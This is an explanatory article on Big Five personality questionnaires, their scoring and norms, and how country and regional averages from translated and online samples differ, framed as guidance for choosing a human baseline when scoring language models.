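# Regional Variation in Human Big Five Scores and Its Use as a Baseline for Language Models

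## The Big Five, questionnaire norms and what "compared with people" means

The Big Five are five broad personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) that psychologists use to summarise how people differ. Scores come mostly from questionnaires in which people rate statements about themselves. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and report, for example, that a model is more agreeable or less neurotic than people. "People" here means the particular group whose average score is compared with the model's, and readers easily overlook which group that is. Human averages differ by country, sample and questionnaire, so the same answers from a model can look high compared with one group's average and ordinary compared with another's.

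### The five traits

The Big Five traits came more from the dictionary than from any theory of the mind. *The Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John and Srivastava, 1999) recounts the history. In 1936, the psychologists Allport and Odbert collected almost 18,000 terms for describing people from an English dictionary. Cattell later reduced 4,500 of them to 35 variables. In 1961, Tupes and Christal reanalysed ratings from eight samples, ranging from airmen to graduate students, and repeatedly found five groups of descriptions that tended to go together. The traits are called "big" because each covers many narrower ones, called facets.

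The definitions below follow John and Srivastava. The sample items come from a free 50-item questionnaire that the IPIP (International Personality Item Pool) publishes.

- Extraversion is an energetic approach to the social and material world, and includes sociability, assertiveness and positive emotion. "Am the life of the party."
- Agreeableness is a prosocial attitude to others as opposed to an antagonistic one, with altruism, trust and modesty among its parts. "Sympathize with others' feelings."
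- Conscientiousness is the impulse control that lets people plan, follow rules and finish tasks. "Am always prepared."
- Neuroticism is a tendency to feel anxious, nervous, sad or tense. Its opposite pole is emotional stability. "Get stressed out easily."
- Openness is the breadth, depth and originality of someone's mental life. "Have a vivid imagination."

The labels "agreeableness" and "openness" are misleading, and both matter for language models. John and Srivastava complain that "agreeableness" wrongly implies submissiveness. The trait does not mean going along with whatever others say, so flattering its users does not make a chatbot agreeable. Openness correlates only weakly with intelligence and is not a measure of it.

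### From answers to a score

The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 items, which John and Srivastava reprint with the scoring key. Respondents rate each item from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Nine items measure agreeableness. Five describe an agreeable person, such as "Is helpful and unselfish with others", and four describe the opposite, such as "Starts quarrels with others". Agreeing with any of these four indicates lower agreeableness, so the scorer reverses the answers to them by subtracting each from 6, which turns a 1 into a 5 and a 2 into a 4.

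Suppose somebody answers 4, 4, 4, 5 and 4 to the agreeable phrases and 2, 1, 2 and 3 to the disagreeable ones. After reversal, the last four become 4, 5, 4 and 3. The nine numbers add up to 37, so their mean is 4.11. If the scorer forgot the reversal, the same answers would give a mean of 3.22, and a fairly agreeable person would appear close to neutral.

The University of Salford's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* page and the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* page both sum the item scores instead of averaging them, which would give this person 37 out of a possible 45. Extraversion has eight items and openness has ten, so one person's sums for these two traits are on different scales.

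### The main questionnaires

| Questionnaire | Items | Items per trait | Where it came from | Name of the neuroticism scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO PI-R | 240 | 48 | Costa and McCrae, 1992; commercial | Neuroticism |
| IPIP-NEO-120 | 120 | 24 | Johnson, 2014; free counterpart to the NEO PI-R | Neuroticism |
| BFI-2 | 60 | 12 | Soto and John, 2017; revision of the BFI | Negative Emotionality |
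| IPIP 50-item markers | 50 | 10 | Free items built to match Goldberg's 1992 adjective lists | Emotional Stability |
| BFI (BFI-44) | 44 | 8 to 10 | John, Donahue and Kentle, 1991 | Neuroticism |
| TIPI | 10 | 2 | Gosling, Rentfrow and Swann, 2003 | Emotional Stability |

The NEO PI-R takes about 45 minutes and gives scores for 30 facets as well as the five traits. Researchers turn to substitutes because of its length and price. Johnson (2014), in *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*, shortened a free 300-item imitation of the NEO PI-R to four items per facet. In a community sample of about 500 people, trait scores from the shortened version correlated with those from the NEO PI-R at between .76 (agreeableness) and .87 (neuroticism).

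Soto and John, in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, rebuilt the BFI with 15 facets and equal numbers of reversed and unreversed items on every scale, so that a habit of agreeing with everything cancels out. They also renamed neuroticism "Negative Emotionality" and openness "Open-Mindedness". Gosling, Rentfrow and Swann (2003), in *A very brief measure of the Big-Five personality domains*, introduced the Ten-Item Personality Inventory (TIPI) for studies that have only about a minute for a personality questionnaire. They hoped researchers would use a longer one whenever possible.

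The instructions are also part of the questionnaire. In the IPIP's sample form, respondents describe themselves in relation to people they know of the same sex and roughly the same age. It is unclear how this instruction should apply to a language model. It is also an open question whether these questionnaires measure anything like personality in a model.

### Why raw scores do not transfer

Some of the obstacles are clerical. The TIPI runs from 1 to 7 and the BFI from 1 to 5, so a 4 is the midpoint of the first scale but above the midpoint of the second. A high score on the fourth trait means an anxious respondent on the BFI but a calm one on the 50-item markers. IPIP's *Information about Norms and Data Sets* recommends avoiding one public file of 19,719 respondents, partly because its documentation doesn't make clear which direction that trait is scored in.

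Rescaling and flipping would fix all of that, but not differences in content. John and Srivastava point out that the NEO questionnaires count warmth under extraversion, while the BFI counts it under agreeableness. The IPIP-NEO-120 includes voting for liberal candidates in openness. The BFI's developers tried items on liberal and conservative values but dropped them because students' answers did not correlate well with the rest of the scale. Modesty makes up a sixth of the IPIP-NEO-120's agreeableness score but has no item among the 50 markers, so training a model to be modest about itself could raise its agreeableness score on the first questionnaire but not on the second.

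Even items that clearly belong to the same trait differ in how readily people agree with them. Nordmann (2022), in *Personality and individual differences*, reports BFI-2 results from 9,561 people. About 500 were first-year students at the University of Glasgow, and most of the rest were people the students recruited through social media. They averaged 4.05 on the respectfulness facet of agreeableness and 3.22 on the trust facet, each measured with four items on the same scale. A questionnaire with more items on trust and fewer on manners would have given the same people a lower agreeableness score without any change in how agreeable they were.

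High correlations between questionnaires don't solve this problem. When 462 Berkeley undergraduates filled in both the BFI and the NEO-FFI, a 60-item relative of the NEO PI-R, John and Srivastava found an average correlation of .73. But a correlation only measures how similarly two questionnaires order people. Their scores can still differ in level, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers correlate perfectly but almost never show the same number.

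### Norms, z, T and percentiles

Interpreting a raw score requires a norm, which shows how a specific group of people scored on the same questionnaire. A norm includes at least the group's mean and standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely scores spread around the mean. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of scores lie within one SD of the mean.

Say a language model scores 4.2 on BFI-2 agreeableness. Nordmann's respondents had a mean of 3.70 and an SD of 0.60. The standardised difference, z, is the distance from the mean in units of the SD:

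z = (4.2 − 3.70) / 0.60 = 0.83

A T-score carries the same information on a scale where the group's mean is 50 and its SD is 10:

T = 50 + 10 × 0.83 = 58.3

The percentile is the percentage of the group who score lower. If the scores followed a normal curve, a z of 0.83 would be roughly the 80th percentile. Nordmann notes that agreeableness was skewed, with few very low scorers, so 80 is an approximation. Anyone with the raw data can find the exact percentile by counting the people who scored lower.

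Whether 4.2 is high depends on the trait and the questionnaire. On extraversion, the same respondents averaged 3.09 with an SD of 0.79, so 4.2 would be at about the 92nd percentile. On the TIPI, Gosling and colleagues give an agreeableness mean of 5.23 and an SD of 1.11 for 1,813 students at the University of Texas. An average of 4.2 over several runs of that questionnaire (a single run averages two items, so its score can only move in half-point steps) would be 0.93 SDs below the mean, at around the 18th percentile.

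Even when the questionnaire and the trait are fixed, a norm depends on who was sampled. Nordmann's heterosexual respondents averaged 3.34 on extraversion and the asexual respondents 2.61, so a score of 3.0 is below average in the first group and above average in the second. Asexual people made up a quarter of the sample, against perhaps 1% of the population, because one group of students was very successful at recruiting them. The overall mean of 3.09 partly reflects this recruitment, so a model "compared with people" through this norm is compared with that particular mix of respondents.

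The IPIP publishes no norms because it regards most of them as misleading, since it is rarely obvious that a user's sample belongs to the population the norms describe. It prefers local norms, so a teacher giving feedback to a class should compare each student with the class. This advice doesn't apply directly to a language model, which has no local group, so anyone comparing a model with people has to choose a group and name it. *Open-Source Personality Trait Norms for the United Kingdom and Ireland* (Twomey and Johnson, 2022) names its group in the title and gives separate tables by age.

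Measurement error also limits standardised scores. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than noise. For German versions of the questionnaires, *Das Big Five Inventar 2* (Danner, Rammstedt and colleagues, 2018) lists reliabilities for agreeableness of .88 on the NEO PI-R, .75 on the BFI and .37 on a ten-item version of the BFI. Noise widens the SD, which shrinks z. In the standard model of test scores, a true difference of one SD produces a z equal to the square root of the reliability, which is about 0.94 on the NEO PI-R and 0.61 on the ten-item form. A model can therefore look closer to the human average just because the questionnaire is shorter.

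### Three questions behind one sentence

"This model is highly agreeable" might mean that the model scored above the midpoint of the scale, such as 4.2 where the midpoint is 3. This can be checked without human data. Such a score shows that the model on balance endorsed agreeable descriptions of itself, but most people do too. Kajonius and Mac Giolla (2017), in *Personality traits across countries*, compared 22 countries on the IPIP-NEO-120 and found that agreeableness had the highest mean of the five traits and neuroticism the lowest. In Nordmann's sample, all five averages were above 3, including negative emotionality. A model that scored 3.4 on agreeableness would be above the midpoint but half an SD below those respondents' average.

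The sentence might instead mean that the model scored above the average of some population. Only this reading needs a human baseline, which must be a mean and an SD from a named group that answered the same items on the same response scale, scored in the same way. If the claim is about several countries, the questionnaire must also relate to the trait in the same way in each, a property called measurement invariance.

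The speaker may instead be comparing the model with other models. That comparison depends on every model getting the same questionnaire under the same conditions. A model at 4.6 scored higher than a model at 4.2, however people score. A human baseline is needed to express the size of the gap in human terms. The difference of 0.4 is two thirds of an SD among Nordmann's respondents, but would be a different fraction in a group with a different spread. The ranking alone doesn't show whether either model is unusually agreeable by human standards.

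## Country averages from translated questionnaires

A baseline for a country requires answers from people from that country to the same items the model answered, preferably in their own language. A single team can rarely collect such answers in dozens of countries, so the large datasets come from networks of local psychologists who recruited whoever they could reach. They have done this on a large scale with two questionnaires, the 44-item BFI and the 240-item NEO PI-R.

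### Who answered, and in which language

*The Geographic Distribution of Big Five Personality Traits* (Schmitt, Allik and colleagues, 2007) reports BFI data collected as part of a survey about sex. More than 100 researchers in the International Sexuality Description Project handed out the anonymous nine-page survey, and 17,837 people in 56 nations took part. The analysis covers the 17,408 who answered at least 40 of the 44 BFI items.

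The organisers asked each collaborator for at least 100 men and 100 women. The United States had 2,793 people from 13 samples, while Cyprus had 60, Lithuania 94 and Brazil 97. All of these were convenience samples, and most consisted of university students, though those from Finland and Mexico were volunteers from the general community. Schmitt and colleagues suspect that their African students belonged to a narrower elite than the American ones, so the mean for Tanzania may describe Tanzanians less well than the American mean describes Americans.

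The survey was available in 29 languages. Usually a local researcher translated it, a second person translated the result back into English, and the two settled any differences. Some errors remained. In the German version, the item "can be tense" became a phrase meaning "reacting in a somewhat relaxed manner". Schmitt and colleagues noticed this only after collecting the data, and reversed the answers from Austria, Germany and Switzerland. They made similar corrections to a few items from Ukraine, Malaysia and South Korea. Reversing the answers corrects their direction but doesn't make the item equivalent to the original, since someone can be tense at times and still react in a fairly relaxed way.

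Respondents in India, the Philippines, Hong Kong, Lebanon, Malta and six of the seven African countries answered in English rather than in a translation. Those in the seventh, the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DR Congo), answered in French. English or French was a second language for most of these people, and the BFI worked less well in some of these regions.

| Region | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness |
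|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | .84 | .77 | .79 | .82 | .79 |
| Western Europe | .84 | .68 | .82 | .82 | .79 |
| East Asia | .72 | .64 | .73 | .75 | .78 |
| South and Southeast Asia | .64 | .57 | .71 | .77 | .68 |
| Africa | .55 | .62 | .68 | .63 | .58 |

These are reliabilities, calculated from how consistently people answered the items within a scale. Because measurement noise shrinks z, a true difference of one SD on extraversion would give a z of about 0.92 against the North American samples and 0.74 against the African ones.

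In 2002 the psychologist Robert McCrae published mean NEO PI-R scores for 36 cultures, using data that other researchers had already collected. Researchers later used these means in studies of national happiness, corruption, innovation and the spread of pathogens, although some of the samples were very small (65 Black South Africans, 67 Italians and 71 Zimbabweans).

In 2017, Allik, Church and colleagues extended the collection to 71,334 people from 76 samples, covering 62 countries or cultures and 37 languages (*Mean Profiles of the NEO Personality Inventory*). They searched the literature, asked other researchers for unpublished means and added data of their own. The collection also includes a few samples tested with the NEO-PI-3, a slightly reworded edition with nearly identical averages.

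This method produced uneven samples. The largest has 7,292 Estonians, and the next largest has 5,669 people from one isolated district of Sardinia. Respondents in nine African countries answered in French. The Bulgarian sample was random and representative, which is rare in this literature.

### Why the United States scores 50

Both collections report country averages as T-scores with the United States as the reference group, so a country at 45 is half an American standard deviation below the American mean. Schmitt and colleagues concede that this may look "unnecessarily ethnocentric" but give two reasons for it. Earlier work, including McCrae's, had used the United States, so keeping it made the results comparable. An average of all 56 nations would also depend on which nations took part, so a later study with a different set would have a different reference point.

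The second reason is a good argument for a fixed reference group, but any large and well-measured country would serve. The choice doesn't distort comparisons between countries, because it shifts all their scores together. However, a T-score of 50 here is the mean of a mostly student American sample, and readers may mistake it for the average of humanity. Only seven of the other 55 nations scored above the United States on conscientiousness: DR Congo, Ethiopia, Tanzania, Israel, Zimbabwe, Finland and Botswana. The 55 national means average 46.8, so a model that matched the American mean exactly would be about a third of an SD above the average of the other nations.

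The American SD is also unusually large; only Mexico and Australia had a larger average SD across the five traits. On extraversion, South Korea's SD was 6.7 and the American SD was 10, so the same raw difference is about 1.5 times as many SDs with a Korean baseline as with an American one.

In the NEO collection, Allik and colleagues instead compared men with American men and women with American women, separately for people aged 18 to 21 and those over 21. A country's T-score is the simple average of the four groups' scores. Separate norms matter because women tend to score higher than men on neuroticism and agreeableness, and young adults score lower than older ones on conscientiousness. With a single norm, a sample of young women would make their country look more neurotic than it is.

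Schmitt and colleagues made no such adjustment in their country table, though they report that adjusted scores gave similar results. Their samples were mostly of student age, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Mean openness was 52.6 for Swiss respondents, 49.3 for Austrians and 47.8 for Germans. The Swiss were all students with an average age of 23.6, while the Austrian and German samples included older people from outside universities, so age probably explains some of the Swiss lead. An earlier study of 7,974 people in the German-speaking countries had found that country accounted for only 1.1% of the variance in openness.

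The American norms for the NEO PI-R date from 1992, and even other Americans don't average exactly 50 against them. A second American group in Allik and colleagues' data, from a long-running study of ageing in Baltimore, averaged 53.3 on openness and 47.8 on neuroticism.

### The country means

These are BFI T-scores for seven of the 56 nations, in order of conscientiousness:

| Country | People | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness |
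|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Congo | 192 | 51.2 | 54.8 | 55.7 | 44.6 | 46.2 |
| Finland | 122 | 49.8 | 49.5 | 51.6 | 47.8 | 50.3 |
| United States | 2,793 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Chile | 312 | 47.6 | 47.0 | 49.7 | 51.4 | 54.7 |
| United Kingdom | 483 | 49.8 | 47.3 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 46.0 |
| South Korea | 490 | 44.9 | 44.1 | 40.6 | 54.0 | 44.3 |
| Japan | 259 | 46.7 | 42.2 | 37.8 | 57.9 | 41.5 |

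DR Congo and Japan are the extremes on conscientiousness and on neuroticism. Their gap on conscientiousness is almost 18 points, or 1.8 American standard deviations. Chile has the highest openness mean of all 56 nations and Japan the lowest. Extraversion means range only from 44.9 in South Korea to 52.0 in Serbia, so the choice of country matters much less for that trait.

Schmitt and colleagues doubt that Japanese and Korean people are as undisciplined as these means imply, and suspect that people in both countries judge themselves by stricter standards.

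The article's text sometimes doesn't match its country table. In the text, Japan and Lithuania are the least agreeable nations, but in the table Ukraine scores lower than both, at 39.1. Similarly, Bangladesh and France are the most introverted in the text, but South Korea's extraversion score is slightly lower in the table. The data for Ukraine and South Korea both had to be corrected for mistranslated items, which may or may not explain the discrepancies. Either way, a baseline for these two countries deserves extra caution.

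### How much of the variation lies between countries

Nationality accounts for little of the variation in personality scores, despite a gap of 1.8 SDs between two countries. Schmitt and colleagues calculated eta squared, the share of the variance between individuals that is associated with their country. It was highest for agreeableness and conscientiousness, at .09, so 91% of the variance in each was between people of the same country. It was .07 for openness, .05 for neuroticism and .03 for extraversion. By a common rule of thumb, .01 is small, .06 medium and .14 large.

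Grouping the nations into ten world regions reduced the shares to between .01 (extraversion) and .06 (conscientiousness). A regional baseline such as "Western Europe" therefore loses part of an already small effect.

The NEO data support the same conclusion. Allik and colleagues calculated each sample's mean on each of the 30 facets, and only 38 of these 2,160 means were more than one SD from the American norm. The SD of the sample means averaged 3.48 T-score points across facets, ranging from 2.54 for gregariousness to 5.42 for openness to values (liberal as opposed to traditional attitudes). Individuals within a sample have an SD of about 10, so country means vary about a third as much as individuals do.

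The paper's summary gives a different figure from the same data, describing differences between countries as "about 8 times smaller" than those between individuals. Variance is the square of the SD, so it is 3.48², or 12.1, between samples and 10², or 100, within them. Dividing 100 by 12.1 gives 8.3.

The summary describes this as a comparison with the difference between two randomly chosen people, which is misleading because people picture that difference in points, not squared points. If scores follow a normal curve, two random people from one sample differ by about 11 points on average, and the means of two random countries by about 4, a ratio of roughly three. This ratio is also the relevant one for standardising a model's score, since z is in units of the SD. Replacing one country's mean with another's would typically move a model's z on a facet by about 0.4.

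Personality varies unusually little between countries. Allik and colleagues made the same calculation for two questions from the World Values Survey, which had 82,992 respondents in 57 countries. For "How happy are you?", the variance between countries was 7.6 times smaller than the variance within them, similar to the result for personality. For "How important is God in your life?", the two variances were almost equal.

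The paper concludes that people everywhere could share one scale with only small adjustments. The country means are close together, but this doesn't establish that a given answer reflects the same amount of the trait in each country, because real differences and differences in answering habits can cancel out.

Countries with similar averages are also hard to rank. Translation, recruitment and chance all shift a sample's mean by a few points, and most countries differ by no more than that. The collection has two Spanish-language samples from Spain, with mean neuroticism scores of 57.1 (196 people) and 50.7 (682 people). This 6.4-point gap is larger than the typical gap between two countries.

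### How far the two questionnaires agree

If the BFI and the NEO PI-R both capture national differences, countries that score high on one should score high on the other. Schmitt and colleagues compared their BFI means with McCrae's NEO PI-R means for 27 cultures. The correlations were .45 for conscientiousness and neuroticism, .44 for extraversion, .27 for openness and .22 for agreeableness, and the last two were not statistically significant. When the same individuals fill in the BFI and another Big Five questionnaire, the correlations usually exceed .60. A third questionnaire, by Hans Eysenck, gave a correlation of .49 for neuroticism but only .18 for extraversion across 26 nations.

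The next table compares BFI means with the NEO PI-R means that Allik and colleagues report. The United States scores 50 in every column.

| Country | Conscientiousness, BFI | Conscientiousness, NEO PI-R | Openness, BFI | Openness, NEO PI-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 48.7 | 50.4 | 52.7 | 50.8 |
| DR Congo | 55.7 | 52.9 | 46.2 | 42.9 |
| South Korea | 40.6 | 48.8 | 44.3 | 51.4 |
| Japan | 37.8 | 42.6 | 41.5 | 51.7 |
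| United Kingdom | 46.9 | 57.6 | 46.0 | 56.8 |

Turkey has nearly the same position on both questionnaires. Japan scores lowest in openness among 56 nations on the BFI but above the American norm on the NEO PI-R. The two British means differ by more than one SD on both traits. The British NEO data come from a guide to using the questionnaire at work, so the respondents may have been quite unlike the students and volunteers who took the BFI. The claim that a model is "more conscientious than the average Briton" could be true or false depending on which British mean is used.

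Schmitt and colleagues attribute the weak agreement to several causes, including poor samples. Their 136 French students scored among the most introverted in the study, but France ranked 15th of 36 cultures on extraversion in the NEO data. Leaving France out raised the correlation for extraversion from .44 to .52.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, can also affect scores. Agreeing with eight of the ten BFI openness items raises the openness score, so people who agree with everything appear more open. The NEO PI-R has roughly equal numbers of items worded in each direction. After a statistical correction for acquiescence, the correlation between the two questionnaires' country averages for openness rose from .27 to .40.

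The questionnaires also divide personality differently. Across the 27 cultures, BFI openness correlated .73 with NEO extraversion, far more strongly than with NEO openness.

In countries where men scored high on a BFI trait, women also tended to score high, with correlations from .52 for extraversion to .82 for agreeableness, so the country means are evidently more than noise. But men and women in each country answered the same translation and mostly came from the same universities, so the agreement could come from local wording or recruitment rather than a national difference in personality.

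### Ratings by people who know them

People in some countries may describe themselves more modestly than people in others, and more translation work won't fix this weakness in self-reports. In 2005, McCrae and Terracciano's *Personality Profiles of Cultures* avoided the problem by having students in 51 cultures rate someone they knew well, whether they liked that person or not, on a third-person version of the NEO PI-R. The instructions specified the person's sex and age group (18 to 21 or over 40). The study has 12,156 valid ratings.

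It also dropped the American reference group, because the observer form had no published American norms for college-age people and the researchers thought American norms might seem ethnocentric. They instead standardised scores within each age and sex group across all 51 cultures, so 50 is an international average. Using their own American data as the reference gave very similar results.

Cultures differed less in these ratings than in self-reports. The gap between the lowest and highest means was 8.0 points for conscientiousness, compared with 13.1 in McCrae's self-report data, and 11.2 points for extraversion, compared with 16.0. Some cultures' relative positions also differed. Americans scored 48.8 on conscientiousness, slightly below the international average, and the Japanese scored slightly higher, at 49.5. On the BFI, Japanese students had rated themselves more than 12 points less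 conscientious than Americans.

Across 28 cultures, the observers' means correlated with self-report means as follows:

| Trait | Correlation between observer and self-report means |
|---|---|
| Extraversion | .60 |
| Neuroticism | .52 |
| Openness | .50 |
| Conscientiousness | .35 |
| Agreeableness | .11 |

The values for extraversion, neuroticism and openness are respectable, given that different people made the ratings and described different targets. They suggest that the self-report means for these traits contain real information about countries. Agreeableness has almost no support overall, although the values for some of its facets are much higher, at .72 for altruism and .63 for modesty. This is a problem for comparing language models with people, because agreeableness is one of the traits researchers most want to compare.

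A country's average can depend on which site was sampled. McCrae and Terracciano had four American sites. On extraversion, the ratings from San Francisco State University were exactly in the middle of the 51 cultures, while those from the University of Iowa were above all 51. A study with only one American site could have concluded that Americans are average or that they are the most extraverted people in the world. The three Brazilian sites didn't differ, so sites within a country don't always disagree, but most countries in this literature have only one site, so there is no way to check. McCrae and Terracciano recommend more representative samples of more than 200 people. They have more confidence in broad regional statements, such as that Europeans are on average more extraverted than Asians or Africans.

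### What each dataset is fit for

The BFI means are useful for checking how much a model's BFI-44 result depends on the country it is compared with. They cover many nations with one questionnaire and broadly similar respondents. They are least reliable for countries where samples were small or people answered in a second language, and they describe students better than general populations. The country table contains only T-scores, so a user also needs the raw mean and SD of a comparable American sample to convert them into raw means that can be compared with a model's raw score.

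The NEO means are the better choice for a study that uses the NEO PI-R, especially if it examines facets or includes countries that the BFI project didn't cover. Researchers using these means need the 1992 American norms, and have to decide which age and sex group to apply to a language model, which has no age or sex. The free IPIP-NEO-120 can't replace the commercial NEO PI-R here, because scores don't transfer from one questionnaire to the other.

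Numbers from the accepted manuscript by Allik and colleagues are worth checking against the journal version because the manuscript's appendix seems to contain errors. It lists Zimbabwe at exactly 50.0 on all twelve facets of agreeableness and conscientiousness, which is the American norm group's average by definition. The row for the newest Estonian sample repeats a run of Czech values, including in its five trait scores.

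The observer ratings are mainly useful for checking the self-report means. They are not a baseline for a model's answers about itself, because describing an acquaintance is a different task. They give some reason to trust a country's self-reported average for extraversion, but almost none for agreeableness. None of these three datasets is strong enough evidence to claim that a model is more agreeable than the people of one country but less agreeable than those of another.

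## Country and regional averages from online volunteers

The human data most often available for comparison with a language model come from websites that give visitors a free personality profile in return for their answers. These datasets are much larger than those that local psychologists collected. Two of them are free to download with every individual answer, so anyone can calculate a country's mean and SD. Their size makes chance error tiny, but it does not correct the bias that arises because participants chose to visit the site and had to be able to read English.

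### The main files

| Collection | Questionnaire | Size | Countries | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson's file | IPIP-NEO-120 | 619,150 people | 239 countries or regions | English |
| Open 50-item file | IPIP 50-item markers | 1,015,341 records | 224 country codes | English |
| Gosling–Potter project | BFI-44 | 2,672,820 people in one analysis | 102 with at least 300 people each | English, Spanish, German, Dutch |

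Johnson collected the first file on a university website that people found through search engines or word of mouth. Sixty percent of the respondents were female, and the average age was 25 (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Machine-Learning Decomposition Identifies a Big Two Structure in Human Personality*). Respondents named the country to which they felt they belonged most, "whether by virtue of citizenship, length of residence, or acculturation", so a Korean student who had lived in Toronto for years could reasonably have picked either country.

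*The economics of global personality diversity* (McCarthy, Gong and colleagues, 2025) analysed 760,242 people from 135 countries who took the 300-item version between 2001 and 2022. Their median age was 22, and 59% were from the United States.

The Open-Source Psychometrics Project, a website of free personality tests, released the 50-item file on 8 November 2018. The file contains a million records, which are often described as a million respondents even though some people took the test more than once. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) kept only records with 50 valid answers and an internet address that appeared once, which left 603,322. This filter also removes genuine respondents, because everybody on a university network may share one address. *Deep Learning-Based Estimation and Goodness-of-Fit for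 Large-Scale Confirmatory Item Factor Analysis* (2021) applied different rules to the same file and kept 548,389. Studies that use this file may therefore have different baselines, so each should state its filter.

A hobbyist's page, *Data Analysis of Big Five Results*, counts 546,403 American records in the unfiltered file, or 54% of the total. The United Kingdom, Canada and Australia come next, with far fewer. The site inferred each country from technical information rather than asking participants. The file doesn't include age or sex, so nobody can adjust its averages for either.

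Its respondents rate themselves as very open. *Recovering Nonlinear Functions of Latent Variables* (2026) reports a mean openness score of about 39 out of 50, or 3.9 per item, in a random subsample of 10,000.

The Gosling–Potter project has run since 1998 and uses the same 44-item BFI as the 56-nation study by Schmitt and colleagues. *The Well-Being Benefits of Person-Culture Match Are Contingent on Basic Personality Traits* (Gebauer, Eck and colleagues, 2020) describes the data up to March 2015. The respondents' average age was 25.5, and two thirds of them chose to answer in English. More recent analyses include about 6 million people. This would be the best source of online BFI baselines, but researchers have to ask the project for access.

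In Dave Bartram's 2013 study, over a million people in 31 countries took the OPQ32, a commercial questionnaire about behaviour at work, and Bartram derived Big Five profiles from their answers. He found lower openness and agreeableness in East Asia than in Europe. Kajonius and Mac Giolla cite the study as evidence that national differences in personality are related to cultural values. Its results can corroborate a pattern found elsewhere, but they can't serve as the baseline for a model that answered IPIP or BFI items.

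### Twenty-two countries in English

Kajonius and Mac Giolla selected people in Johnson's file who were aged 19 to 69 and came from countries with more than 1,000 respondents. This left 130,602 people in 22 countries, with an average age of 28. The next table gives the means for nine of these countries, in SDs from the average of the whole sample.

| Country | People | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness |
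|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | 1,267 | 0.17 | −0.10 | 0.50 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| United States | 25,000 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.20 | −0.06 | −0.22 |
| India | 4,844 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.17 | −0.04 | 0.10 |
| China | 2,363 | −0.15 | −0.28 | 0.11 | −0.35 | −0.20 |
| Germany | 1,930 | 0.00 | −0.28 | 0.08 | −0.24 | 0.25 |
| Canada | 27,120 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| South Korea | 1,549 | −0.22 | −0.47 | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
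| United Kingdom | 20,966 | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.23 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Finland | 1,792 | −0.37 | −0.26 | −0.39 | −0.04 | 0.41 |

Romania scored highest on conscientiousness and Finland lowest. A model that matched the average of the whole sample would score half an SD below the Romanian average and 0.39 SDs above the Finnish average. Only Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore and South Korea scored lower than the United States on openness.

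Kajonius and Mac Giolla had predicted that such differences would be small, which they called the "similarities hypothesis". They tested it in three ways.

The researchers first checked whether the 24 items of each trait were related to one another in the same way in every country. Nearly all the results were acceptable on one measure of fit. For another, the comparative fit index, the more lenient of the usual minimums is .90. No country reached it for extraversion or openness, and only France did for agreeableness. Extraversion values ranged from .75 in China to .89 in Sweden. This is weak evidence that the traits are similar across countries, since a statistical model that fits badly everywhere doesn't show that a trait means the same thing everywhere.

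In the second test, which looked at sex differences, women scored higher than men on neuroticism and agreeableness in all 22 countries, but the size of the gap varied. The agreeableness gap was 0.22 SDs in Malaysia and 0.68 SDs in the Netherlands.

The third test measured how much of the variance in each of the 30 facets was associated with country, after controlling for sex. Values below 5% counted as similar, a threshold set in advance. The average was 1.8%, with a range from 0.5% for friendliness to 5.3% for liberalism. The square root of 1.8% is about 0.13, so the typical respondent's country had a facet mean about 0.13 SDs from the overall average.

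Liberalism was the only facet above the threshold, and its items may not mean the same thing in every country. For example, one item is about voting for liberal candidates. In Australia the Liberal Party is the main conservative party, so agreeing with the item can mean something quite different there than in the United States.

### How far the similarities hypothesis holds

The translated BFI data would not have passed the same test, because their figures for agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness were 7% to 9%. Those figures are for whole traits rather than facets, but whole-trait figures can also be calculated from the means and sample sizes that Kajonius and Mac Giolla published. These are about 1.4% for agreeableness, 2.4% for conscientiousness and 3.0% for openness, still far below the BFI figures.

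Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of countries. The BFI study covered 56 nations, including several in Africa, while Kajonius and Mac Giolla's only African country was South Africa. Their sampling also limited how much countries could differ, because every participant could read English, had internet access and was interested enough in personality to spend 20 to 30 minutes on a questionnaire. An English-speaking Romanian who seeks out an American psychology site may be more like its Canadian visitors than the average Romanian is like the average Canadian.

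Kajonius and Mac Giolla acknowledge these limits but argue that people with poor English are unlikely to seek out a long English questionnaire, and that the items are short and concrete. They also suggest that a homogeneous sample may be a strength, because fewer things other than nationality differ between the groups. That is a good argument for using the sample to isolate an effect of nationality, but not for using it to estimate the average for Romania, which includes the people the sample leaves out.

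The 1.8% could be too low as an estimate for whole populations, but it could also overstate differences in the traits themselves. People in different countries may use the response scale differently, in which case some of the 1.8% reflects that rather than personality.

In later data from the 300-item version, McCarthy and colleagues found a slightly higher figure, with country accounting for 3.3% of the variance in the median facet across 135 countries instead of 22. Their estimates also ranged much more widely, from about 1% for gregariousness to about 18% for cheerfulness. Kajonius and Mac Giolla found only 2.0% for cheerfulness, using items from the same pool. Neither the longer scale nor the extra countries obviously explains this ninefold difference, and the 18% figure needs replication before anyone relies on it.

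Every dataset supports the conclusion that most variation lies within countries, but the choice of country can still matter for a baseline. Variance explained is an average over everyone in the sample, while a comparison with a model usually involves one or two countries. In the same data that gave the 1.8% figure, replacing Finland with Romania as the baseline changes a model's position on conscientiousness by almost 0.9 SDs.

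### Who makes up an "international" average

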